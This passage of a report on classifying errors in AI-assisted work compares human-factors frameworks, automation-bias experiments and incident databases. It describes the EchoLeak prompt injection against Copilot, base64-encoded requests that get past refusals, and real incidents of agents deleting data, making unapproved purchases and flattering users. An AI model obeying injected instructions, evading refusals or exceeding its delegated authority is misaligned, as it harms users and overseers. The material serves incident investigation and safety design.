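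When investigators choose a code from the technological environment category, the instructions require them to decide which higher-level resource and policy codes go with it. An investigator who blames the approval screen must therefore also examine how the company designed or bought it.

Another instruction directs the inquiry back towards the individual. The Department holds that every unsafe act has at least one "individual precondition". Suppose the screen showed only the agent's sentence, with nothing to contradict it. Inattention doesn't fit an engineer who read that sentence carefully. PC110 applies when the person would easily have noticed something if directed to it, and here the screen showed nothing else to notice. An investigator who takes the rule literally will still have to find a flaw in the engineer. The better rule for AI-assisted work appears elsewhere in the same guide,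 which requires only "at least one precondition" of any kind. That precondition could be the screen or the agent.

Codes in the upper tiers are also open to hindsight bias, because most contain a verdict such as "ineffective", "inadequate" or "failed to". The company removed the second confirmation, but an investigator would need further evidence to conclude that it assessed the change badly. Engineers may have been clicking through both confirmations in a few seconds, and the company may have reasonably concluded that the second added nothing. Latent conditions can result from sound decisions, as Reason acknowledged. Unlike OP002, OC004 allows for this, because it refers only to a change of equipment that resulted in a hazard. An investigator who finds that the manager failed, rather than the engineer, needs just as much evidence about what the manager could have known.

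### From the control room to the agent

The agent that issued the command appears in this coding only as PE205, a single code that has to cover everything an agent can do wrong. The code belongs to a group that also covers seats, switches and radios.

An air-crash analysis shows what happens when error categories cover only people. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri examine the loss of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A faulty sensor gave a false reading to flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software relied on that sensor alone, although a second one gave a very different value. The failure modes in their method describe crews. Their diagrams contain 13 occurrences of these modes, some for possible rather than actual errors, and no failure modes for the software. They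 conclude that researchers should define failure modes for AI systems as well. The software in the crash was conventional automation, but an investigator of the lost records who used only human categories would also list only human failures.

One set of categories for agents comes from nuclear power. Human reliability analysis estimates how, and how often, operators fail at a task, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was concerned that the estimates varied with the method and the analyst. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a method meant to reduce that variation. An analyst describes an accident scenario, identifies the tasks that a safe outcome depends on, and draws the paths by which a control-room crew could fail at them. For each path, the analyst selects failure modes such as "Critical Data Misperceived" or "Misinterpret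 Procedure". Each mode has a decision tree of the conditions that make it more or less likely, and a panel of experts estimated the error probability for each combination of conditions.

The failure modes are based on a general account of what operators have to do. A literature review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had identified five functions: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. Xing and colleagues call them "macrocognitive" because they concern thinking in real working conditions rather than in the small laboratory tasks used in much of psychology.

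Ezell and colleagues applied the first four to AI agents, calling them observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. The error probabilities can't be applied to agents, because the experts estimated them for trained crews following well-developed procedures.

Ezell and colleagues left out teamwork, which matters when a person and an agent share a task. The agent's sentence to the engineer omitted the server's identity. In the nuclear method, "Critical Data Miscommunicated" is a separate failure mode, and Stroeve and colleagues likewise have a category for communicating incorrect or unclear information. With only four functions, an investigator has to record the uninformative sentence as a badly executed action or as the result of an earlier error. Anyone using the framework for AI-assisted work would benefit from restoring teamwork as the fifth function.

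### System, context and cognitive error

Ezell and colleagues call errors in the four functions cognitive errors. They place these errors last in the causal chain and trace them to system and contextual factors.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) and the scaffolding (code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). If users reward agreeable answers over correct ones, for example, training on their feedback can make a model flatter them. Scaffolding can cause failures even when the model works well. A programming agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffolding did not pass on all the error messages.

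Contextual factors are specific to a particular deployment and concern its task, tools or information. For example, a customer-support agent that normally looks up a person's order history before giving advice might give generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the lookup. The failure is contextual because a tool became unavailable while the model and its instructions stayed the same.

Some causes fit both groups. An agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, is part of the system but also expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever category best helps to find a remedy. That is sensible within one investigation, but it makes records from different investigations harder to compare. A developer who can retrain the model and a customer who can only rewrite the request may file the same cause under different headings.

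Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four cognitive errors with a coding assistant that adds Stripe, a payment service, to a web application. In an observation error, the assistant overlooks an existing endpoint (an address at which the application accepts requests) and plans a duplicate. In an understanding error, it misinterprets what a subscription plan involves and omits the code for recurring billing. In a decision-making error, it builds its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's components, which carry less security risk. In an action error, it writes the planned code without proper error handling.

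The example is clear because the reader already knows the cause. An investigator starts with the finished code, and the same duplicate endpoint could have come from several causes. If the log shows that the assistant never opened the file with the original endpoint, observation is a reasonable category. If it opened the file and then proposed a replacement, decision fits better. If the scaffolding cut the file short before passing it to the model, the main fault lies in the system, because the model never received the rest of the file. A better index of the code would help in the first case but not in the second.

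### What the categories found in EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues also apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an incoming email could cause Copilot to reveal confidential data even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues mention no harm to customers, so EchoLeak was a near miss if incidents are defined as events that cause harm.

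Under system factors, they list scaffolding that did not filter the malicious input or stop the confidential output, though they note that its design isn't public. The contextual factor is an inbox that Copilot could access and an outsider could send text to. They offer two possibilities for the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, which would be an error of understanding, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be an error of decision-making. Public information doesn't show which occurred. To find out, investigators would need the activity log, the model's reasoning text, and records of Copilot's defences before and after the repair.

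A model may fail to separate commands from other text, or it may separate them and give the wrong one priority. Knowing which error occurred matters less for prevention than for training the next model. A filter that stops confidential data from leaving would work in either case, as would keeping untrusted email away from the assistant. But the two errors need different corrections in training.

EchoLeak also shows why neither HFACS nor the agent framework is enough alone. HFACS starts from an operator's unsafe act, but the user did nothing. The agent framework covers what the software did, but has no tier for supervision or the organisation. With it, an investigator can record that Copilot had access to an inbox full of untrusted text, but not who at Microsoft reviewed that design or under what pressure. The investigator could use the agent categories for the software's part in the failure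 and HFACS's upper tiers for the decisions behind it.

### Coding the agent that proposed the deletion

The contextual factors are the easiest to establish in the invented case. The configuration file was outdated, which is an information problem. The credentials gave the agent more access than its task needed, which is a tool problem. The request may also have been unclear, since it called for removing expired test records but did not specify a database.

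The system factors are guesses until somebody examines the agent. Its system prompt may not have included an instruction to confirm a database's identity before deleting anything, and its scaffolding evidently didn't stop a deletion when the label and the server disagreed. Training may also have contributed, but one deletion isn't enough evidence to establish that.

Investigators can disagree about the cognitive error even when the facts are clear. The agent read the label "staging" correctly but drew a false conclusion about what it referred to. Understanding is the more natural category, because Ezell and colleagues list "conclusions based on misleading information" under it. An investigator could still defend observation by arguing that the agent looked only at the file when it should have looked at the server. The nuclear method has a failure mode for that, "Wrong Data Source Attended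 to", but its "Data Misleading or Not Available" mode would fit the deletion just as well.

Stroeve and colleagues have a useful rule for such disputes. Investigators should use their perception category only with evidence that the operator did not perceive some information properly. They put problems of interpretation under planning and decision-making, so the agent's error would have yet another name in their scheme. Applied to the agent, the rule favours understanding unless the log shows that something relevant was in the agent's input and had no effect on the proposal:

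| What the log contains | Category | Change it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The file's label, and no other information about the database | Understanding | Make the agent query the server before proposing a deletion |
| An earlier tool result with the server's real name, which the proposal ignores | Observation | Have ordinary software put the server's name into every proposal |
| Both names, and reasoning text that mentions the conflict | Decision-making | Block any deletion while the names disagree |

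Anyone with the log can check the inputs and outputs behind the first two rows. The third row depends on the reasoning text, which may not reflect what determined the proposal.

If the first row is correct, "understanding error" may be an unfair description of the agent. Its only source was wrong, and a careful person with the same file would have written the same sentence. Dekker's principle that people's actions make sense given what they know applies here in a modest form. An investigator should ask whether the output followed reasonably from the input before looking for a defect in the agent. In that case, the contextual factor explains most of the error, and retraining the agent to reason better would not have saved the data. Failing to check could still be a defect, but only if the company had reason to expect the agent to check.

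### Whether the categories attribute a mind to software

One objection to words such as "observe" and "understand" is that they attribute a human mind to a computer program. An investigator who writes that the agent "failed to understand" may then treat it as a careless colleague, recommend telling it to take more care, and not examine the company's decision about credentials.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in an agent's output or behaviour. They don't assume that agents think as people do, or that the four functions perfectly match how agents work. The categories are meant for forming hypotheses and describing problems such as an overlooked input.

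The nuclear method gives this answer some support. Xing and colleagues define a crew failure mode as what an outside observer would say went wrong, given an understanding of what the crew should have been doing. An observer can say that a crew "read the wrong data", for example, without access to anyone's thoughts. If analysts can describe people's errors from the outside, they can do the same for software.

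But the nuclear analysts' method also connects failure modes to research on attention, working memory and other mechanisms, which helps to explain why a crew might miss an alarm and what would make that less likely. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalent science for agents is at an early stage. An investigator therefore learns less from "failed to allocate attention" when it describes an agent than when it describes a pilot. The framework also presents the four functions as consecutive steps, repeated from task to task, and nobody has shown that a model's processing divides up that way.

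Some AI systems refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when a user writes it in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Ezell and colleagues use this as an example of an understanding failure, because the system is "unable to recognize" the encoded text as a malicious request. That classification goes beyond what anyone can observe, which is only that the system refuses one version and carries out the other. It is also odd to say that understanding failed, since the system must have extracted the request's content to carry it out. Another explanation is that training taught the system to refuse requests in ordinary language, but the refusals did not extend to encoded ones. That would be a system factor, which calls for a different remedy.

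The example still serves the purpose they introduced it for. They connect it to evidence that models can succeed at a task in English and fail at the same task in another language. In both cases, inputs with the same meaning produce different behaviour. A developer who notices this pattern can test for more cases of it, whether or not anyone calls it a failure of understanding.

A hypothesis also has to predict something. Suppose the investigator of the lost records suspects an observation error because the server's real name was deep in a long tool result. Moving the name next to the file's label should then lead the agent to write "production", or at least to mention the conflict. If the agent instead treats the file as authoritative, it should still write "staging" after the move. The company can run both versions many times if it still has the same model and settings. The investigator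 can use either test without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

Applying a human error category to an AI agent is defensible when an investigator can restate the category in terms of the agent's inputs and outputs. An investigator who offers the category as the explanation repeats the fault that critics found in "loss of situation awareness". For example, "the server's name was in the agent's input and not in its proposal" is a safer finding than "the agent failed to notice the server's name".

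### Causes without a human counterpart

Borrowed categories also direct attention to the causes that people and agents share, but some human causes have no equivalent in software. Version 8.0 of HFACS has 14 codes for physiological conditions, including fatigue and decompression sickness. None of these can affect an agent, although a long session may leave it with more text than it can process properly.

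Other causes exist only for software. When a developer updates a model, every copy running the new version changes at once, so a flaw in the update can affect them all. A misleading memo sent to a hundred engineers has a less uniform effect, because some will misread it, some will ignore it and a few will ask what it means. For example, a flawed update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flattering. The following month, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

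A hundred wrongful deletions by copies of one agent in the week after an update may have a single cause, whereas the same number by a hundred engineers would suggest a hundred sets of circumstances with something in common. An investigator who codes each of the agent's deletions as a separate understanding error will miss a shared cause. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to state the exact model and system version, and developers to log what changed between versions.

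Training can also introduce faults that have no close parallel in a person's education. Someone may plant false or malicious material in the training data. A model may memorise personal information and reproduce it for a stranger. Further training for one task can erase something the model learned earlier. This loss could be the cause if a new version of the invented agent stopped looking up server names.

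Shared faults would also weaken review by a second copy of the same agent, which the company might add instead of restoring the second human confirmation. Both copies have the same training, and if both read the outdated file, the second is likely to approve what the first proposed. Two engineers checking a proposal may both be tired, but they differ in experience and in what they happen to know about the databases.

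## Experiments on people who supervise AI

An investigator makes a causal claim by writing that the engineer approved the deletion out of "complacency" or because they were "out of the loop". Researchers have tested such claims for decades by giving people an automated assistant, making it fail and comparing how people cope under different conditions. In recent experiments, the assistant is a language model or an AI agent.

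### Taking over from a failed system

A person is "out of the loop" when they lose track of a task because they supervise it instead of doing it. Endsley and Kiris tested this idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice, and kept different amounts of control. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because participants shifted from active to passive processing. On this account, people take in more about a route when they work it out themselves than when they watch a program do it.

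Results from one task are weak evidence of how general the effect is. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, consider its selection criteria reasonable. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much the automation did. Automation ranked higher if it took over more of a step, or a later step, in the sequence from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A tau of 1 means that the rankings match, −1 that one reverses the other, and 0 that they are unrelated.

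| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown, with people in control | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked but hurt when it failed. The figures show the direction and consistency of the effects, but not how many extra errors people made.

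The damage was greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this line, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. An approval workflow also crosses it, because the agent chooses the action and the engineer only accepts or rejects it. However, the average appears to be based on only two experiments, both by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis.

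Of the 11 experiments, five found less situation awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found more awareness. Endsley's study with Kiris found less (tau = −0.84), while her study with Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found more (tau = +0.60). An investigator therefore can't assume that the engineer knew less just because the agent did more of the work.

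Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, although the few that used experts showed the same pattern. More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can be used to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because such systems differ in kind from simple ones. They are addressing designers who want to choose a level of automation from laboratory results, but the same doubt applies to an investigator who wants to use those results to explain a single approval.

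### Freezing the task to ask questions

The best-known direct measure of awareness in these experiments is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which researchers freeze a simulation and question the operator. They write the questions beforehand from a list of what the operator needs to perceive, understand and foresee. They blank the screens during each freeze so that the operator can't look up the answers, and they freeze the simulation at unpredictable times so that the operator can't prepare.

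If enough engineers took part in a simulation of the invented incident, researchers could compare the proportion of correct answers after forty approvals with the proportion after two. They could also compare two screen designs.

SAGAT depends on recall, so an engineer who doesn't remember the server's name, but knows where to find it and always looks before approving, would get a low score and still do the job safely.

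Onnasch and colleagues also accepted indirect measures of awareness, counting it as a sign of poor awareness when a participant followed wrong advice or missed a problem because the automation raised no alert. This is understandable in a synthesis of experiments that measured different things, but part of the −0.29 therefore depends on the circular inference that Dekker objects to, in which an error is the evidence for the lost awareness that is supposed to explain it.

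After a real incident, investigators can't obtain a SAGAT score, because the engineer now knows which database it was. An interviewer can ask the same questions, but hindsight will affect the answers. A replay with other engineers measures only what those engineers notice.

A company could collect similar data before anything goes wrong. Once or twice a week, the approval tool could blank the screen and ask the engineer which database the pending command would affect. The answers would show how often engineers know the target under normal conditions, but would probably overstate it, since engineers who expect a question may read more carefully. The check would also almost certainly miss the approval that led to a failure, because it would interrupt only a few approvals a month.

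### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the evidence and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. So an investigator who calls an engineer complacent should be able to name the other work that took the engineer's attention.

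Automation bias is a tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines it more narrowly as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. By that definition, the engineer showed no automation bias if the screen displayed only the agent's sentence, because there was no contradictory information to disregard.

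The review's clearest estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
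|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The run of good suggestions at the start resembles the engineer's forty harmless approvals, but Dratsch and colleagues did not vary its length, so the experiment does not show whether the run made the radiologists more trusting. The suggestions were also simulated, and they were wrong far more often than a usable product's would be. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the percentages directly to practice.

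### Doctors with a language model that is sometimes wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations generated by ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received recommendations without planted errors, while the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The three physicians who scored the answers were blinded.

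Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-set group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did not lower scores in those three cases, the loss in the altered cases was about twice the average loss.

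The training did not fully protect the doctors from wrong AI advice. Whether it reduced the harm is unknown, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference does not measure bias alone. It combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice gave the other group. For example, a doctor who rejected a wrong recommendation and then missed a difficult diagnosis would lower the group's average without having deferred to the AI.

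An experiment with an unaided baseline can show whether wrong advice does harm or only fails to help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which presumably refers to the odds.

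People can also give AI advice too little weight. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 participants, and the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with conventional resources. Many of the physicians who had the model evidently had good advice available and didn't benefit from it. An investigator therefore can't assume that someone who accepted a bad proposal was deferring to the AI.

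### Warnings and explanations

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of warnings about AI accuracy. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the warnings, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

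The interval includes benefits too small to matter, and the trial did not test the two parts of the warning separately. The traffic light averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so it gave the physicians new evidence about which recommendations to doubt. A banner with the words "check carefully" gives an engineer no such evidence, and this trial is no reason to expect it to help much.

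The evidence that explanations help is weaker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that visual or written reasons for an AI system's decision don't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently. A link to the server's own record might therefore have helped the engineer more than a paragraph on why the agent considered the deletion safe.

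### People who supervise agents

A person supervising an agent has to judge a series of actions as well as an answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The agent displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots, and asks for approval before an irreversible step. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised several tasks at once.

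Adding a pizza to an online shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. Finding all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of 12. These figures describe the person and the agent together, so they don't show how many of the agent's errors a person caught. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added, but the cart held only two. Like the engineer, the participant checked the agent's work by reading the agent's own description of it, and believed it.

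Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display than with the old one, by 0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but accuracy barely changed (0.18). Participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right when they used the new display (0.85). Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but the rise in confidence suggests that a company that adds information to its approval screen may make reviewers more confident in the errors they miss.

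Some people miss an AI agent's actions because they are looking at another part of the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants who oversaw web agents described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions. They often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. An investigator with only the activity log might record the missed actions as inattention.

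*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the deletion. Thirty-six people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in one condition, contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks in another, and contained a defect that made the checks fail in the third. Every participant worked under all three conditions while the researchers recorded clicks, gaze and heart activity.

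Participants readily found defects that made a check fail, but they often missed silent ones and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it. The proposal to delete records from "staging" was also a silent defect, since no check failed and no warning appeared. If the results apply to this case, the engineer's confidence would have been normal for someone in that position and not a sign of unusual carelessness.

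Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they deliberately checked less when a task was unimportant or the tool had done well before. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking, one of them when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. The logs could be identical in both cases, but an investigator could ask the engineer to justify only a deliberate choice to check less.

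### From a general effect to one approval

An experiment can show that a condition makes an error more frequent. This doesn't prove that the condition caused a particular error, because some people make the same error without it.

The mammogram figures show how large the gap can be. Inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating 80.2% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and 20.3% of the time when it was right. If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, about 20 in every 100 ratings would have been wrong anyway. At least 60 of the 80 errors, or three quarters, were then due to the wrong suggestion:

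(80.2 − 20.3) ÷ 80.2 ≈ 0.75

The same calculation gives about two thirds for the very experienced radiologists. Someone who blamed the suggestion for one such error would probably be right, but could not confirm it from the percentages.

The investigator of the lost records can't do the calculation, because nobody has measured how often engineers approve a wrong deletion after forty harmless approvals or at the start of a shift, and rates for mammograms don't transfer to databases. The experiments show that the proposed causes are plausible, but evidence that one of them contributed to the loss has to come from the case itself.

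| Claim about the engineer | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | A screen recording shows the engineer answering messages between approvals, and checks became rarer as the agent kept succeeding | The engineer had no other work at the time, or opened the server's record before approving |
| Automation bias | The screen or a colleague contradicted the agent, and the engineer accepted the proposal anyway | Nothing available to the engineer contradicted the agent |
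| Out of the loop | The engineer used to delete records by hand, no longer knew how the databases were arranged, and took a long time to diagnose the outage | The engineer could describe both databases accurately and found the fault at once |

The experiments on taking over from automation are the least applicable to the deletion. They mostly concern what people do after automation fails, and the engineer had nothing to take over until the records were gone. "Out of the loop" might explain a slow recovery better than it explains the approval.

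Approval times are the easiest evidence to obtain. If the engineer spent 40 seconds on each of the first few proposals and eight seconds on each of the later ones, the run of approvals may have changed how the engineer worked. If the first approval of the day also took eight seconds, the run explains little about the engineer's speed. Even a clear decline could have another cause, because people get faster at reading a familiar format. Dissanayake and colleagues make the same point about logs in general. A pause may mean that someone was reading carefully or had left the desk, and a burst of clicks may be thorough inspection or routine.

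A screen recording can resolve some of this by showing which panels were open and whether another window covered the proposal. Cabin video gave investigators similar evidence about the driver after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Most companies don't record their engineers' screens, and doing so continuously would be a considerable intrusion to capture a rare event. Saving a copy of each approval screen as the engineer saw it is cheaper and less invasive, and would show whether anything on it contradicted the word "staging".

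An engineer may have been inattentive without that having caused the failure. Suppose a recording proves that the engineer was reading email and never looked at the proposal. If the screen showed only the agent's sentence, an attentive engineer would have read "staging" and very likely approved the proposal too. The inattention would still be worth correcting, but correcting it would probably not have saved the data.

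The company can also run its own experiment by connecting the approval screen to a disposable copy of the databases and giving its engineers a normal shift's worth of proposals, one of which names the wrong database. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would see that proposal third, and the rest would see it 41st. If 20% of the first group and 60% of the second approved it, at least two thirds of the second group's errors would be due to the proposal's later position. That result would justify a limit on approvals per shift, even though the engineer who deleted the records might have made the same mistake early in the shift.

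## Collections of incidents coded by category

Experiments can show that a condition makes an error more likely, but researchers decide which conditions to test. To learn what goes wrong in ordinary use, they have to collect and sort real incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives 12 failure modes, or recurring forms of failure between people and AI agents, from 695 published incidents.

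### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues started with records from two public collections: 2,249 from the AIAAIC repository, which lists controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. To find the records that concerned agents, they searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked these against the linked news reports and excluded 255, of which 135 did not concern a real agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 arose outside the interaction between an agent and people, for example in a dispute over training data.

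They also screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that proportion holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents and caught roughly three quarters of the eligible ones. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, so the missed incidents probably affect the counts more than the list of categories.

The absence of near misses from the collection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know which safeguards work. If the engineer in the invented case had refused the agent's proposal, no journalist would have heard about it, and the study's rules would probably have excluded it anyway. Wang and colleagues point out that an approval step can fail because the agent skips it, because it is missing for the one operation that matters, or because people come to approve proposals without checking them. Their incidents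 are good evidence that these failures happen. But a company deciding whether to restore a second confirmation also needs to know how many bad proposals such steps stop, which a collection of failures can't show.

### The twelve failure modes

Two of the researchers wrote a short description of what had broken down in each of 200 randomly chosen incidents. They grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They used a 2019 set of guidelines for human-AI interaction to arrange the groups by stage: during the interaction, when something is wrong, and over time. An incident can belong to several groups, and the average is about 1.6 groups per incident.

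They also coded how much the agent did on its own. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each of the agent's contributions. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the user only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes the results. The engineer's deletion would count as high autonomy, because the engineer only approved it. The collection has 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high.

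| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *During the interaction* | | | | |
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 184 | 40 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 | 0.85 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 | 0.89 |
| *When something is wrong* | | | | |
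| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |
| *Over time* | | | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 | 0.81 |

All 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. In a boundary violation, the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In a low-autonomy case, a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In a high-autonomy case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The purchase was harder to undo than the edited picture, which the student could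 discard.

Boundary violations make up 38% of the incidents at each level of autonomy. "No timely intervention", in which people can see a failure but can't stop it before it takes effect, accounts for 1% of the low-autonomy incidents and 22% of the high-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from such differences, but the obvious explanation for this one is that an agent can finish a harmful series of actions before anyone reacts, as the one at PocketOS did in nine seconds. Wang and colleagues classify the Replit deletion as insufficient control, and an outage that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused as overextended authority.

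These figures, like the counts from pilots' voluntary reports, are not rates, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. The counts also depend on what journalists find worth reporting, and Wang and colleagues warn that severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language stories may be over-represented. The 38 cases of limited visibility are probably an undercount, because news reports describe what an agent did but seldom what was on the user's screen at the time.

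The comparison between the two levels has other weaknesses, most of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The incidents date from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mainly in the later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. Nearly two thirds of the incidents used to develop the categories were at low autonomy. A collection with more autonomous agents might have produced a different list, which makes it less significant that all 12 modes occur at both levels. The high-autonomy group also combines people who approve a plan in advance with people who see only a summary afterwards, although the two had very different chances of preventing harm.

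### Coding events instead of awareness

Wang and colleagues defined each mode by evidence that a coder could find in the source reports, and avoided inferring anyone's intentions or mental state. Endsley's categories are harder to apply because coders have to decide whether a person overlooked a fact, misread it or forgot it, and a news article rarely contains enough information to tell.

Under the 12 modes, the deletion in the invented example is a boundary violation, because the engineer asked the agent to remove test records and it deleted live ones. The failure also went undetected, because nobody noticed the wrong label before the command ran. Limited visibility applies too if the screen showed only the agent's sentence, and "no effective repair" applies if the company can't restore the records. A coder can assign all of these modes without judging how carefully the engineer read. "Failure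 goes undetected" means only that nobody caught the error, without the blame implied by Endsley's "failure to monitor or observe data".

The method still relies partly on mental states, because a boundary violation depends on what the user "understood they had delegated". In the deletion case this is easy to judge, since the request mentioned test records. When the request is vaguer, the coder has to rely on what the user told a reporter after the harm, and a user who has just lost years of family photographs is likely to remember asking for very little.

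The 12 modes also leave out most of what HFACS covers in its upper tiers. A coder has nowhere to record that the company removed the second confirmation, or who granted the agent access to both databases. This is partly because neither repository has a field for the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person last gave input, whether a checkpoint existed, or whether anyone could undo the result. An investigator can use the 12 modes to describe how control broke down between the person and the agent, but needs other categories and evidence to explain why the company arranged the work that way.

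### Causes that outsiders have to infer

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes an earlier attempt to code causes directly. In its scheme for the AI Incident Database, annotators label a system's goal, the technology behind it, and the technical reasons for its failure. "Open source" in the title means that the incidents are publicly known.

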